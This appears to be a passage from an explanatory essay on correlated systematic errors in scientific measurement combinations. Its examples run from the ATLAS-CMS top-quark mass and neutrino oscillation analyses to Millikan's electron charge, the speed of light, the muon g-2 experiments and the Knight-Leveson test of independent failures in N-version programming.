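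Here $\rho_k$ is the strength for category $k$, $a_{ik}$ is the amount by which that category's error typically shifts measurement $i$, and $\sigma_i$ is the measurement's total uncertainty. (For two measurements from the same experiment, $\rho_k$ is usually 1 or 0.)

The most precise input is a CMS measurement at 8 TeV that uses events with one lepton and several jets. The energy of b-quark jets contributes 0.32 GeV to its total uncertainty of 0.48. In the ATLAS measurement from events with two leptons, the same category contributes 0.30 GeV out of 0.84. If the error shifts both masses in the same direction, it adds

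$$\frac{0.85 \times 0.32 \times 0.30}{0.48 \times 0.84} = 0.20$$

to their correlation. For the ATLAS measurement with one lepton and jets, the category contributes only 0.03 GeV out of 0.91, which adds just 0.02.

That contribution is so small because the ATLAS physicists fitted the energy scale of b-quark jets and the top-quark mass to the same events, which increased the statistical uncertainty. According to *First combination of Tevatron and LHC measurements of the top-quark mass* (2014), an early version of the method at 7 TeV reduced the b-jet uncertainty to 0.08 GeV but added a statistical uncertainty of 0.67 GeV. Other experiments don't share this statistical error, and it shrinks with more data. At 8 TeV, the ATLAS measurement with one lepton has a larger total uncertainty than the one with two leptons, but a slightly higher weight in the combination (0.17 compared with 0.16) because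 its errors are less correlated with those of the CMS measurement.

### Why the sign matters

The same error can raise one measured mass and lower another, because the analyses extract the mass from different quantities. The product $a_{ik}\,a_{jk}$ is then negative, and so is that category's contribution to the correlation.

Suppose that two results each have an independent error of 0.4 GeV and a shared error of 0.3 GeV, for a total uncertainty of 0.5 GeV. If the shared error moves both results in the same direction, their average has an uncertainty of 0.41 GeV. If it moves them in opposite directions, it cancels out of the average, and the uncertainty is 0.28 GeV. Treating the total errors as independent would give 0.35 GeV, which is too low in the first case and too high in the second. The shared error is also easier to find in the second case, because the difference between the results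 contains twice the error instead of none.

An earlier CMS combination treated all correlations as positive. For the joint combination, the collaborations included negative ones, as ATLAS already did, and this helped make the CMS result more precise. They also changed how CMS treated jet flavours, meaning whether a jet came from a b quark, a lighter quark or a gluon. CMS had assumed that the energy errors for different flavours were fully correlated, while ATLAS had assumed they were uncorrelated. Adopting the ATLAS assumption changed the CMS mass by 1 MeV and its uncertainty by 10 MeV, compared with a total uncertainty of 420 MeV.

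Two assumptions about whether the ATLAS measurements share an error changed completely. The correlation for b-jet identification between one analysis and the others went from 1 to 0, because that analysis used a different algorithm. The correlation for pile-up, the extra proton collisions in the same bunch crossing, went from 0 to 1 for measurements at the same energy. Together, these changes moved the ATLAS mass by 20 MeV and left its uncertainty the same to the quoted precision.

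The sign of a correlation is sometimes unknown. For example, the b-jet identification category in ATLAS combines several sources whose overall direction isn't clear. The collaborations assumed a positive sign for such categories and then tried a negative one, which changed the mass by at most 41 MeV.

### Changing the assumptions

To test the strengths, the physicists varied each one over a range that they considered plausible and repeated the combination. The largest effect came from the energy of b-quark jets. The two collaborations had also estimated most of these correlations ten years earlier, when they combined their first results with those of CDF and D0, the two experiments at the Tevatron, a proton-antiproton collider near Chicago. The strengths they assumed between ATLAS and CMS were quite different:

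| Category | Strength in 2014 | Strength in 2024 | Range tested in 2024 | Half the resulting change in mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy of b-quark jets | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.5 to 1 | 26 MeV |
| Identification of b-quark jets | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 1 MeV |
| Extra gluon radiation | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 7 MeV |
| Colour reconnection (part of hadronisation modelling) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 3 MeV |
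| Parton distribution functions | 1 | 0.85 | 0.5 to 1 | 1 MeV |
| Pile-up | 1 | 0.85 | 0.5 to 1 | 2 MeV |

Three of the 2014 values lie outside the range tested in 2024. The categories and analyses had changed in the meantime, so some of the differences may be justified, but the tested ranges probably don't cover everything that a reasonable physicist might assume. Even so, the mass would hardly change. It varies linearly with the correlation strengths, and going back to a correlation of 1 for gluon radiation would move it by only about 14 MeV.

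The 2014 combination used 11 measurements, six from the Tevatron and five from the LHC, and gave a mass of 173.34 ± 0.76 GeV. If all 11 had been independent, the uncertainty would have been about 0.47 GeV. Because the correlations had so much influence, the collaborations repeated the combination with other assumptions, such as a b-jet correlation of 1 instead of 0.5 between CMS and the other experiments.

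The results for each collider show what such tests can detect. A joint fit gave 173.41 ± 0.91 GeV for the Tevatron and 173.26 ± 0.94 GeV for the LHC, with a correlation of 0.36. The BLUE formula gives the following results for other correlations:

| Correlation between the colliders | Combined mass (GeV) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 173.34 ± 0.65 |
| 0.36 | 173.34 ± 0.76 |
| 0.7 | 173.34 ± 0.85 |

The correlation affects the uncertainty considerably but barely changes the mass. The two results have similar uncertainties and lie only 0.15 GeV apart, so any reasonable weights would give nearly the same average. A stable mass is therefore good evidence that the choice of correlations didn't bias the average, but it is no evidence against an error common to every input. Such an error would stay in the average whatever correlations the physicists assumed.

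### Errors on errors

The sizes of the systematic errors are uncertain too. Physicists often estimate them from a limited number of simulated events, so the estimates fluctuate. For the 2024 combination, the collaborations varied the systematic uncertainties at random within their statistical precision and recalculated the mass each time. The mass typically varied by 63 MeV, more than twice the effect of changing any single correlation strength in the scan.

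Other error estimates, such as those based on the difference between Pythia and Herwig, would remain doubtful even with more simulated events. Canonero and Cowan (2024) developed a way to allow for this in *Correlated Systematic Uncertainties and Errors-on-Errors in Measurement Combinations*.

In an ordinary combination, each source of systematic error can shift the results, but the fit adds a penalty of $z^2$ to chi-squared for a shift of $z$ times the estimated uncertainty. Canonero and Cowan treat the true uncertainty as unknown, with a relative error $\varepsilon$ on its estimate. For a single source, the penalty becomes

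$$\left(1+\frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\right)\ln\left(1+2\varepsilon^2 z^2\right)$$

When $\varepsilon$ is very small, this is the same as $z^2$. When $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, meaning that the estimate could easily be wrong by half, a shift of three times the estimated uncertainty adds a penalty of 5.1 instead of 9. The fit can then more easily attribute a discrepancy to an underestimated error.

Canonero and Cowan applied this to the ATLAS-CMS combination, treating each of the eight largest systematic uncertainties in turn as itself uncertain. The mass always stayed within 0.1 GeV of the original value. The total uncertainty was also stable, except that it grew from 0.33 to roughly 0.36 GeV when the estimated uncertainty for b-quark jets was treated as 50 percent uncertain. That estimate is a difference between the results of two methods, so an error of this size is quite plausible.

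The method matters more when the inputs disagree. Canonero and Cowan showed this by adding an imaginary measurement of 174.5 ± 0.64 GeV, almost three standard deviations from the rest. An ordinary combination gives 172.91 ± 0.29 GeV, so the uncertainty falls even though the new result conflicts with the others. If the systematic uncertainty of the new result is itself uncertain, the outlier gets less weight, the combined mass moves back towards its original value and the uncertainty can rise by up to 25 percent.

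However, the method responds to disagreement among the results, so it cannot detect a shared error that moves them all together. The analysis also kept the correlation strengths the collaborations had chosen. Some of the published correlation matrices were mathematically inconsistent because they implied a negative variance for certain combinations of the results. Canonero and Cowan adjusted the matrices slightly to correct this, with little effect on the mass.

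### Parton distribution functions and the W boson mass

Parton distribution functions account for only 0.02 GeV of the uncertainty in the top-quark mass, so their correlation is unimportant there. They matter more for the mass of the W boson. At proton colliders, physicists usually measure this mass in decays to a charged lepton and a neutrino. The neutrino escapes, so they compare the lepton's momentum at right angles to the beam with simulations that assume different W masses. Parton distribution functions affect the simulated W bosons' speed along the beam and the direction of their spin, which in turn affect which leptons reach the detector and with what momentum. An error in these functions can bias every experiment that measures the mass this way.

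Using a different set of functions in each experiment reduces the problem only if the sets have independent errors. For the 2014 top-quark combination, CDF, D0, ATLAS and CMS used four different sets, but all four came from the CTEQ family of fits. The collaborations assumed a correlation of 1 between experiments at the same collider and 0.5 between the Tevatron and the LHC. The Tevatron produced most of its top quarks from a quark and an antiquark, while the LHC produces most from gluons, so an error in the functions affects the two differently. A separate calculation for the rate of top-quark production had given a correlation of 0.5 to 0.6.

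Several groups of physicists fit parton distribution functions using many of the same measurements. In *Correlation and Combination of Sets of Parton Distributions*, Ball, Forte and Stegeman (2021) tested how much of the correlation between the groups' sets the data explain, both for sets that use the same fitting method and for sets that use different ones. They found that a sizable part of the correlation does not come from the data. The measurements don't determine the functions uniquely, so the fits also depend on other choices. The overlap in data would therefore be a poor estimate of the total correlation.

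Ball and colleagues also found that using this data-based correlation to merge several sets can give inconsistent results. They recommend the simpler method used for PDF4LHC15, a widely used joint set. This method pools samples from the individual sets instead of averaging the sets as if they were separate measurements. Suppose three sets predict the same value, each with an uncertainty of 3 percent. Pooling them leaves the uncertainty at 3 percent. A weighted average would reduce it to 1.7 percent if the sets were treated as independent, or to 2.4 percent if their correlation were assumed to be 0.5. If the true correlation were 0.9, the correct figure would be 2.9 percent, much closer to the pooled result than to either weighted average.

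### T2K and NOvA

Two neutrino experiments, T2K in Japan and NOvA in the United States, have much less in common than ATLAS and CMS do. Each sends a beam of muon neutrinos through the ground and counts how many have changed type when they reach a distant detector. In *Joint neutrino oscillation analysis from the T2K and NOvA experiments*, Abubakar, Acero and colleagues (2025) combined the two data sets for the first time.

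| | T2K | NOvA |
|---|---|---|
| Energy of the protons that make the beam | 30 GeV | 120 GeV |
| Typical neutrino energy | 0.6 GeV | 2 GeV |
| Distance to the far detector | 295 km | 810 km |
| Far detector | 50,000 tonnes of water | 14,000-tonne tracking calorimeter |

The physicists examined three possible sources of correlation. Both experiments make neutrinos by firing protons at graphite, so they could share uncertainties about the particles that emerge. But the proton energies differ, and the collaborations adjusted their models to different external data. The detectors use different technologies, and each collaboration calibrates its own. Abubakar and colleagues decided that they did not need to correlate the beam or detector uncertainties at the current level of precision.

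They did expect a correlation in the models of how neutrinos interact with nuclei, because the underlying physics is the same and both collaborations often use the same external data to adjust their models. But the collaborations use different simulation programs, and their models have almost entirely different parameters, so the physicists couldn't assign a correlation category by category as ATLAS and CMS did. A common model that covers both energy ranges would solve this, but theorists haven't yet developed one far enough.

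Abubakar and colleagues instead tested whether leaving out the correlation would matter. They considered three quantities: the difference between the squares of two neutrino masses, one of the angles that describe how neutrino types mix, and a phase that could make neutrinos and antineutrinos behave differently. For each quantity, they found the systematic parameter that influenced it most in each experiment. They then fitted simulated data three times, treating the two parameters as fully correlated, uncorrelated and fully anticorrelated, even if a link between them made no physical sense. None of these choices changed the results significantly.

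This test is useful because it doesn't require anyone to know the true correlation. It works well here partly because statistical uncertainties are still larger than systematic ones in both experiments. Systematic errors will become more important as the experiments collect more data, and Abubakar and colleagues say the tests will need repeating. They also point out that several small errors could combine to imitate a change in the neutrino properties even if no single parameter does, and they examined such combinations separately.

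Each collaboration can run the joint fit in its own software to check the statistical calculation. Both fits use the same descriptions of the two experiments, though, so any error in those descriptions would affect both.

### Errors with no entry in the matrix

The tests for T2K and NOvA vary parameters that are already in the models, just as the top-quark tests vary the strengths of existing categories. The sum in the formula for $r_{ij}$ covers only errors that somebody has identified and estimated, so an unlisted error has no $a_{ik}$ or $\rho_k$. Setting an error's correlation to zero would keep its contribution to each measurement's own uncertainty, but omitting the error removes that contribution as well. If the omitted error shifted all the results by the same amount, the correct calculation would add its variance to every entry in the covariance matrix.

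One effect in the top-quark measurements came close to this. When a b quark from a top decay radiates gluons, the simulation must assign the recoil to a particle. PYTHIA 6 offers only one way to do this, so neither collaboration could vary it in the original analyses, and none of the 25 categories is specifically for it. Studies with the newer PYTHIA 8, which has more than one option, showed that the choice can shift the reconstructed mass by up to about 70 percent as much as the b-jet energy uncertainty does. The collaborations repeated the combination with an additional uncertainty of that size in every measurement. The combined mass rose by 35 MeV and its uncertainty by 20 MeV. The effect was small, but physicists could estimate it only after someone had identified the choice and written software with an alternative.

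Another limitation is that all the measurements determine the mass parameter in the simulation, which isn't exactly the same as the pole mass, a standard definition that theorists use in calculations. The 2014 paper puts the expected difference at up to about 1 GeV, three times the total uncertainty of the 2024 combination. The correlation matrix doesn't include this difference because the combination gives only the simulation's mass. Anyone who uses the result as a pole mass has to add an uncertainty for the conversion, and more measurements calibrated in the same way would not reduce that uncertainty.

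## Shared people, equipment and expectations

An error missing from every published error budget may become apparent years later, when a better measurement disagrees with the old ones. Researchers have counted how often this happens in physics and other fields. The counts are good evidence that scientists underestimate their errors, but they don't measure how many of those errors were shared between experiments.

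### Surveys of past measurements

Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, compared successive measurements of quantities such as the speed of light with the uncertainties physicists had reported. They calculated a surprise index, the fraction of new results more than 2.3 reported standard deviations from the old result. If errors were normally distributed and the reported uncertainties were right, the index would be about 2 percent if the new results had negligible error, and about 4 percent if their errors were half as large as the old ones. The actual figure was between about 10 and 40 percent, according to Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*.

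Henrion and Fischhoff point out that estimating a systematic error always involves some judgement, and they compare their findings with psychological research on overconfidence. When psychologists ask people for a range that should contain the right answer 98 percent of the time, the answer typically falls outside it in 20 to 45 percent of cases. This happens with experts as well as lay people.

Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, examined about 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities, each measured at least five times. They came from compilations in particle physics, nuclear physics and medicine, and from comparisons in which many laboratories measure the same thing. He paired every measurement of a quantity with every other and divided their difference by their combined uncertainty:

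$$z_{ij} = \frac{|x_i - x_j|}{\sqrt{u_i^2 + u_j^2}}$$

Here $u_i$ and $u_j$ are the reported uncertainties. Large values were far more common than a normal distribution allows:

| Field | Measurements | $z$ above 2 | $z$ above 3 | $z$ above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle physics | 8,469 | 16% | 7.5% | 2.4% |
| Nuclear physics | 12,380 | 16% | 8.2% | 3.3% |
| Fundamental constants | 320 | 22% | 14% | 7.8% |
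| Medicine | 5,580 | 18% | 7.4% | 2.0% |
| Laboratory comparisons | 14,097 | 35% | 23% | 12% |
| Normal distribution | | 4.6% | 0.27% | 0.00006% |

Bailey found that leaving out results from before 2000 made little difference in most fields, so outdated methods can't be the main reason. *Underestimation of Hubble constant error bars* (2024) warns against complacency about the Hubble constant, the expansion rate of the universe. The specialists who measured it in the 1970s were also convinced that their error estimates were right.

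Shared errors make the percentages in the table too low. If two results have equal uncertainties and a correlation of $r$, the standard deviation of their difference is $\sqrt{1-r}$ times the value Bailey's formula gives. With a correlation of 0.5, a disagreement that should count as 5 standard deviations therefore appears as 3.5. Bailey couldn't work out the correlation for individual pairs, but he describes his results as lower limits, partly because of such correlations.

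### Shared methods or expected answers

Physicists can underestimate their errors even when their experiments have no errors in common. *Hubble tensions* (2022), a survey of 163 values of the Hubble constant, explains that before about 2000, astronomers usually ignored systematic errors and seldom tested their uncertainties by comparing independent methods. Each group could have made these mistakes on its own.

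Bailey found that physics results published at about the same time agree better than those published further apart, but he saw no such pattern in medicine. He suggests that physicists may have used common methods or been influenced by their expectations. For example, a physicist may keep looking for mistakes after getting a surprising answer but stop after getting the expected one. In both cases, the results will cluster around one value and may later move together to another. A survey that contains only values, uncertainties and dates can't distinguish the effect of common methods from that of expectations.

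The laboratory comparisons come closer to separating these influences, because the participants don't know the expected value or each other's results. Their results also disagree most often. That could be because expectations suppress disagreement elsewhere, but it could also be because many of these laboratories measure things like contamination in food, where mistakes in handling samples are common. Bailey adds that even these laboratories share instruments and procedures, so their results would probably disagree more if they were fully independent.

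Leading national laboratories agree much better when they compare physical standards such as length and mass. They share methods and regularly check their results against each other, which makes them more consistent but not necessarily more accurate. As Bailey points out, physicists may discover a bias in a standard method only when they introduce a new method.

One of Henrion and Fischhoff's examples is stronger evidence for the influence of expectations. Several experiments measured the ratio between the theoretical definition of the ohm and the ohm maintained by the United States National Bureau of Standards, which everyone knew should be 1. Henrion and Fischhoff found that the uncertainties were too small for every quantity they examined except this one. *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* treats the agreement as too good to be true and concludes that the experimenters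 had somehow steered their results towards 1. Overestimated uncertainties could also explain the agreement, but they would be unusual because physicists so often underestimate them.

### The electron charge and the viscosity of air

The charge of the electron is a clearer case, because physicists eventually found the faulty input. From about 1907 to 1917, the American physicist Robert Millikan watched charged oil drops move between two horizontal metal plates. Without a voltage, a drop soon falls at a steady speed $v_f$, when the resistance of the air balances its weight:

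$$6\pi\eta a v_f = \tfrac{4}{3}\pi a^3\,\Delta\rho\,g$$

Here $\eta$ is the viscosity of air, $a$ the radius of the drop, $\Delta\rho$ the difference in density between oil and air, and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. This gives the radius, which is too small to measure directly. If an electric field $E$ then makes the drop rise at speed $v_r$, its charge is

$$q = \frac{6\pi\eta\,(v_f+v_r)}{E}\sqrt{\frac{9\,\eta\,v_f}{2\,\Delta\rho\,g}}$$

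Viscosity enters the calculation of the charge twice, once in the resistance and once in the radius, so the calculated charge is proportional to $\eta^{3/2}$. (Millikan also applied a correction for very small drops.) A viscosity that is 0.4 percent too low makes the calculated charge of every drop 0.6 percent too low, however many drops the experimenter measures.

Millikan's final value for the electron charge was 4.774 ± 0.002, in units of $10^{-10}$ electrostatic units. In the 1930s physicists obtained a more accurate value indirectly, as NIST's *Introduction to the constants for nonexperts* explains. They measured the Faraday constant $F$, the charge needed to deposit one mole of a substance such as silver, and divided it by the Avogadro constant $N$, the number of atoms in a mole. To find $N$, they used X-rays to measure the spacing of atoms in a crystal. For rock salt, the result is

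$$e = \frac{F}{N} = \frac{2F\rho d^3}{M}$$

where $d$ is the distance between neighbouring atoms, $\rho$ the density of the crystal and $M$ the mass of one mole. The viscosity of air doesn't appear. This method gave 4.8021 ± 0.0009, which is 0.6 percent above Millikan's value and about 13 times their combined uncertainty away from it.

Physicists could use X-rays to find the error only after they had an independent way to measure the spacing $d$. They had calculated it from the Avogadro constant, which they got by dividing $F$ by Millikan's charge, so using that spacing to find the charge would have returned Millikan's answer. Isaac, in *Escape from Zanzibar*, illustrates this circularity with a retired captain who sets his watch by a watchmaker's clock and fires a gun at noon, while the watchmaker sets his clock by the gun. Physicists avoided the circularity by measuring X-ray wavelengths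 with ruled gratings, whose lines are a known distance apart. Because the charge depends on $d^3$, correcting the spacing by only 0.2 percent changed the charge by 0.6 percent.

In the late 1930s, according to NIST, physicists traced most of the discrepancy to Millikan's viscosity value. That value relied almost entirely on a measurement by one of his students, who had made a subtle experimental error. When physicists recalculated Millikan's electron charge with a better viscosity value, the result agreed with the X-ray value.

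The error in the charge had also affected other constants. It made the Avogadro constant 0.6 percent too high when physicists calculated it as $F/e$, and Planck's constant, which relates the energy of light to its frequency, 0.6 percent too low when they derived it from measurements of $h/e$. The resulting values were consistent with one another only because they all relied on the same charge.

In a 1974 lecture, part of which *Hubble tensions* quotes, the physicist Richard Feynman told this history as a warning about expectations. He said that measurements after Millikan's had crept upwards because physicists looked harder for mistakes when their results were far above his. SciPython's *Measurements of the electron charge over time* lists dated values that can test this account. Converted to Millikan's units, some of them are:

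| Physicist and year | Method | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| Millikan, 1917 | Oil drops | 4.774 ± 0.002 |
| Bäcklin, 1929 | X-rays | 4.793 ± 0.014 |
| Bearden, 1931 | X-rays | 4.806 ± 0.003 |
| Bäcklin, 1935 | X-rays | 4.805 ± 0.002 |
| Bearden, 1935 | X-rays | 4.8036 ± 0.0005 |
| Kellström, 1936 | Oil drops, with a new viscosity | 4.818 ± 0.011 |
| Modern value | | 4.8032 |

These values don't rise gradually. The 1929 result was too imprecise to distinguish Millikan's charge from the modern one, and the 1931 result was already slightly above the modern value. Physicists may have adjusted some results towards Millikan's, but the change in method and the faulty viscosity value are enough to explain the main shift.

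### The speed of light

Expectations may have played a larger part in measurements of the speed of light. In 1935 Michelson, Pease and Pearson published a value of 299,774 kilometres per second from nearly 3,000 observations with a rotating mirror. The next few results agreed with it remarkably well:

| Measurement | Speed (km/s) |
|---|---|
| Michelson, Pease and Pearson, 1935 | 299,774 ± 6 |
| Anderson, 1937 | 299,771 ± 15 |
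| Hüttel, 1940 | 299,771 ± 10 |
| Anderson, 1941 | 299,776 ± 14 |
| Modern value | 299,792.458 |

Chi-squared for these four results is about 0.13, when 3 would be typical. Their weighted average, 299,773 with an apparent uncertainty of 5, is about four standard deviations too low.

The physicist Raymond Birge, who compiled recommended values of the constants, later counted eight results from six investigators and four experimental methods. The results agreed about twice as well as expected from their uncertainties. Birge thought it unlikely that such different methods would all have similar errors in the same direction. He suggested instead that an investigator with a new apparatus corrects one fault after another until the result is close to the accepted value, and then stops.

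This is a plausible explanation, but nobody can confirm it without knowing what each investigator corrected and when. Birge may also have made the results look more consistent. He had recommended 299,776 ± 4 in 1934, partly because of preliminary data from the rotating-mirror experiment. He later assigned that experiment an uncertainty of 6 by separating "good" observations from "bad" ones. With all the observations included, the uncertainty is 13.3 and the modern value is only 1.4 standard deviations away.

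The other published values in the table also include a correction that Birge recommended for the speed of light pulses in air. It raised Anderson's 1937 result from 299,764 to 299,771 km/s and Hüttel's from 299,768 to 299,771 km/s. The correction was sound and moved both results closer to the true value, but it meant that Birge's judgement affected several of the measurements he was comparing.

Radar engineers helped expose the error. During the Second World War, British engineers using radio signals to guide bombers found that the recommended value for the speed of light gave slightly wrong distances. In the United States, Carl Aslakson noticed a similar discrepancy between radar distances and ground surveys. After checking his equipment and calculations, he worked out the speed from the surveyed distances, which did not depend on earlier measurements of light, and published 299,792.4 ±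 2.4 km/s in 1949.

### People who work on several results

Birge's role shows how one person can link results from separate laboratories. In modern particle physics, people also move between collaborations, taking their habits and computer code with them. Students in different countries learn the same statistical methods, often from the same textbooks and summer schools. If their training leaves out a source of error, several collaborations may neglect it even if they share no members or software.

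Joint working groups make such links more formal. The LHC Luminosity Monitoring and Calibration Working Group brings together accelerator physicists and members of the experiments. Such a group makes it easier for the collaborations to adopt a common method, including a faulty one like the 2013 beam-beam correction.

The group also helped them correct it. Babaev and colleagues thank several of its members, including Balagura, for discussions of the new correction. Balagura also taught them to use his simulation and added functions they needed. Without these contacts, each collaboration might have taken longer to learn about the problem or corrected it differently.

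The new method still contains choices that the collaborations may share. Babaev and colleagues could not settle which of two reference conditions to use when the beams collide at several points, so they recommend an uncertainty of up to 0.2 percent. They also acknowledge that their estimate for unusually shaped bunches is somewhat arbitrary. Collaborations that adopt both recommendations will share these uncertainties and should treat them as correlated.

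There is very little quantitative evidence on how much overlapping personnel matters. The combinations of top-quark measurements assign correlations to detectors, simulations and theory, but have no category for people. Bailey writes that measurements of the same quantity can never avoid all sharing of people, methods, equipment and biases, but doesn't estimate the effect of shared people separately.

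Bailey's closest comparison concerns recent measurements of stable particles, which have fewer extreme disagreements than older ones. More than a third of the recent measurements come from two very similar experiments, BABAR and Belle. He suspected that correlations between these two might explain the improvement, but found no significant difference between their results and those of other experiments. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of people either, because the two experiments also had similar detectors and methods.

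Author lists are public, so researchers could count the members two collaborations share and test whether pairs with more shared members report closer results. They would also need to account for shared software and equipment, which physicists often bring with them when they move. Even a clear correlation would not show whether shared members had passed on a mistake or helped both groups avoid one.

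### One magnet for two muon experiments

The experiments at Brookhaven, near New York, and Fermilab, near Chicago, measured the muon's magnetic anomaly by storing muons in the same ring-shaped magnet. The magnet, about 14 metres across, travelled from Brookhaven to Fermilab in 2013. David Hertzog and Lee Roberts, who led the Fermilab proposal, had also worked on the Brookhaven experiment.

As a muon circles in a magnetic field $B$, the direction of its spin turns slightly faster than its direction of travel. The difference between the two rates is

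$$\omega_a = a_\mu\,\frac{eB}{m}$$

where $a_\mu$ is the anomaly and $e$ and $m$ are the muon's charge and mass. Physicists measure $\omega_a$ from the positrons that the muons emit when they decay, because the number of energetic positrons rises and falls as the spin turns. They measure $B$ with probes that detect the magnetic response of protons. If the measured field is too high by one part in a million, the anomaly comes out too low by the same proportion.

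The Fermilab physicists adjusted the shared magnet to make its field more uniform and mapped it again, so the experiments don't necessarily share a field error. They also built a new muon supply, which removed most of the unwanted particles, and new pulsed magnets to steer the muons into their orbit. New crystal detectors measured the positrons, and improved tracking detectors showed where the muons were in the ring. These changes could expose many faults in the original detectors or beam.

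However, the two experiments kept the same basic method. Both used electric fields to stop the muons from drifting up or down. An electric field normally also changes their spin rate, but this effect disappears when the muon's total energy is about 29.3 times its rest energy. Both experiments therefore used muons with a momentum of 3.09 GeV, and corrected for the small spread around it. An unknown effect of the fields or the beam motion could have biased both.

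The Fermilab collaboration published its final result in 2025, with an uncertainty of about 0.13 parts per million, compared with 0.54 at Brookhaven. The two results differ by less than 0.2 parts per million. Their agreement is strong evidence against a large error in the parts that Fermilab replaced, but weaker evidence against one in the parts and methods it kept.

An experiment planned at J-PARC, an accelerator centre in Japan, would test more of the method. Its physicists intend to bring muons almost to rest and then accelerate them to 0.3 GeV, producing a beam so narrow that it needs no electric focusing. They could then store the muons in an orbit only 66 centimetres across, using a magnetic field about twice as strong. They would track the positrons with silicon detectors instead of measuring their energy in crystals.

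The J-PARC experiment would avoid the storage ring, the electric fields and the special momentum that the earlier experiments had in common. It would still use protons to measure the magnetic field and depend on the same theory of muon spin. Its initial target uncertainty is about 0.45 parts per million, similar to Brookhaven's. That would be enough to test for a shared error of 2 parts per million, which is roughly the gap between the measured anomaly and older predictions, but too imprecise to test for an error of 0.2 parts per million.

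### What blind analysis removes

The Fermilab muon collaboration used blind analysis to hide its result from itself, as BABAR did with its secret correction factors. Two people outside the collaboration set the frequency of the experiment's clock and kept the exact value secret. The collaboration could study how the muon spins turned, but couldn't calculate the true anomaly until it learned that value.

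In the simple model of shared errors, blinding adds a hidden number $b$ to a result:

$$x_i^{\text{blind}} = T + s + e_i + b$$

The physicists don't know $b$, so they can't stop searching for mistakes just because $x_i$ is close to the accepted value. When the analysis is complete, they subtract $b$, but the shared error $s$ remains. If Millikan had hidden his results this way but used the same viscosity, his value for the charge would still have been 0.6 percent too low.

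Blinding also does not remove mistakes specific to one experiment, such as the bookkeeping mistake in BABAR's latest pion measurement. Expectations can still influence which checks physicists make before revealing the result, and physicists may investigate a surprising result more thoroughly afterwards. A collaboration can reduce this bias by deciding beforehand which checks the analysis must pass and committing to publish the outcome.

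Blinding can help distinguish adjusted results from shared inputs. If several properly blinded experiments agree too closely, the physicists can't have steered the results towards an expected answer. The remaining explanations are chance and overestimated uncertainties, including shared errors that the physicists treated as independent.

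## Measured error correlation in redundant programs and AI models

Researchers can measure how often computer programs or AI models make the same mistakes by giving many of them the same inputs and comparing the outputs with known correct answers. They have usually found that the errors are correlated, even when the programs or models come from separate groups. Rival physics collaborations cannot be tested this way because nobody can rerun the collaborations many times.

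### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In the late 1970s, computer scientists proposed N-version programming to make critical software more reliable. Several teams write programs from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority's answer. The expected benefit depends on the programs failing independently. If three programs each fail independently on one input in a thousand, at least two should fail together on about three inputs in a million.

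Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students wrote 27 programs, 9 at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already run on several million.

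Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1 percent of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those.

If program $i$ fails with probability $p_i$ and the failures are independent, the probabilities that no program fails, that exactly one fails and that more than one fails are

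$$P_0 = \prod_i (1-p_i), \qquad P_1 = P_0\sum_i \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}, \qquad P_{\text{more}} = 1 - P_0 - P_1$$

If the programs had failed independently at the measured rates, there would have been roughly 127 joint failures in a million inputs, about a tenth of the actual number. Knight and Leveson calculated that the excess was 100.5 standard deviations, when 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99 percent confidence.

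Some pairs of programs had strongly correlated failures. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of those and 613 others. Independent programs with these failure rates would fail together on an average of 0.3 inputs per million. The correlation coefficient between the two programs' failures is 0.59.

Majority voting still helped. On average, one program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while a group of three failed on about 40. If the failures had been independent, the group would have failed on about one.

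Many of the joint failures came from similar mistakes in reasoning. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact mathematics but can fail when a computer rounds the numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a line, remembered that the angle between them could be 0 degrees but forgot that it could be 180. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed on all 37 inputs that made the second fail.

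About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of the problem were harder for everyone, and the programmers gave very similar answers when asked which parts had caused the most trouble. Another possibility is that ordinary testing removes unusual mistakes more easily than common ones. Knight and Leveson thought it unlikely that an ambiguous specification had misled several programmers, because an earlier experiment had already exposed the specification's problems. They acknowledged that a fault shared by all 27 programs and the reference program would have gone unnoticed, as the luminosity errors at LEP did.

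### Objections to the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, an early proponent of N-version programming, and three of his former students criticised the experiment for several years. Knight and Leveson answered their criticisms point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics argued that the students had worked too casually and a rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs were more reliable than those in the critics' own experiments, where the critics had published failure rates. They also pointed out that nobody had shown in a controlled experiment that a different process reduces joint failures.

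The critics also cited their own experiment with six programs, in which they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before acceptance testing. But counting identical faults is not enough, because voting fails when several programs go wrong on the same input, even if their faults differ. Knight and Leveson had found that this could happen with seemingly unrelated faults in different parts of two programs. The published reports of the six-program experiment contained no statistical test of independence. The experiment's specification was also 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ.

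The objection about scale is more persuasive. The programs had only a few hundred lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson accepted that their result might not apply to other software, although they noted that the critics' programs were also small.

A NASA-led group later repeated the test with 20 programs from four universities, in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. According to Knight and Leveson, the group also rejected the hypothesis that the programs fail independently, and its members included John Kelly, one of the critics. This replication supports the original result more strongly than any of the arguments about method does.

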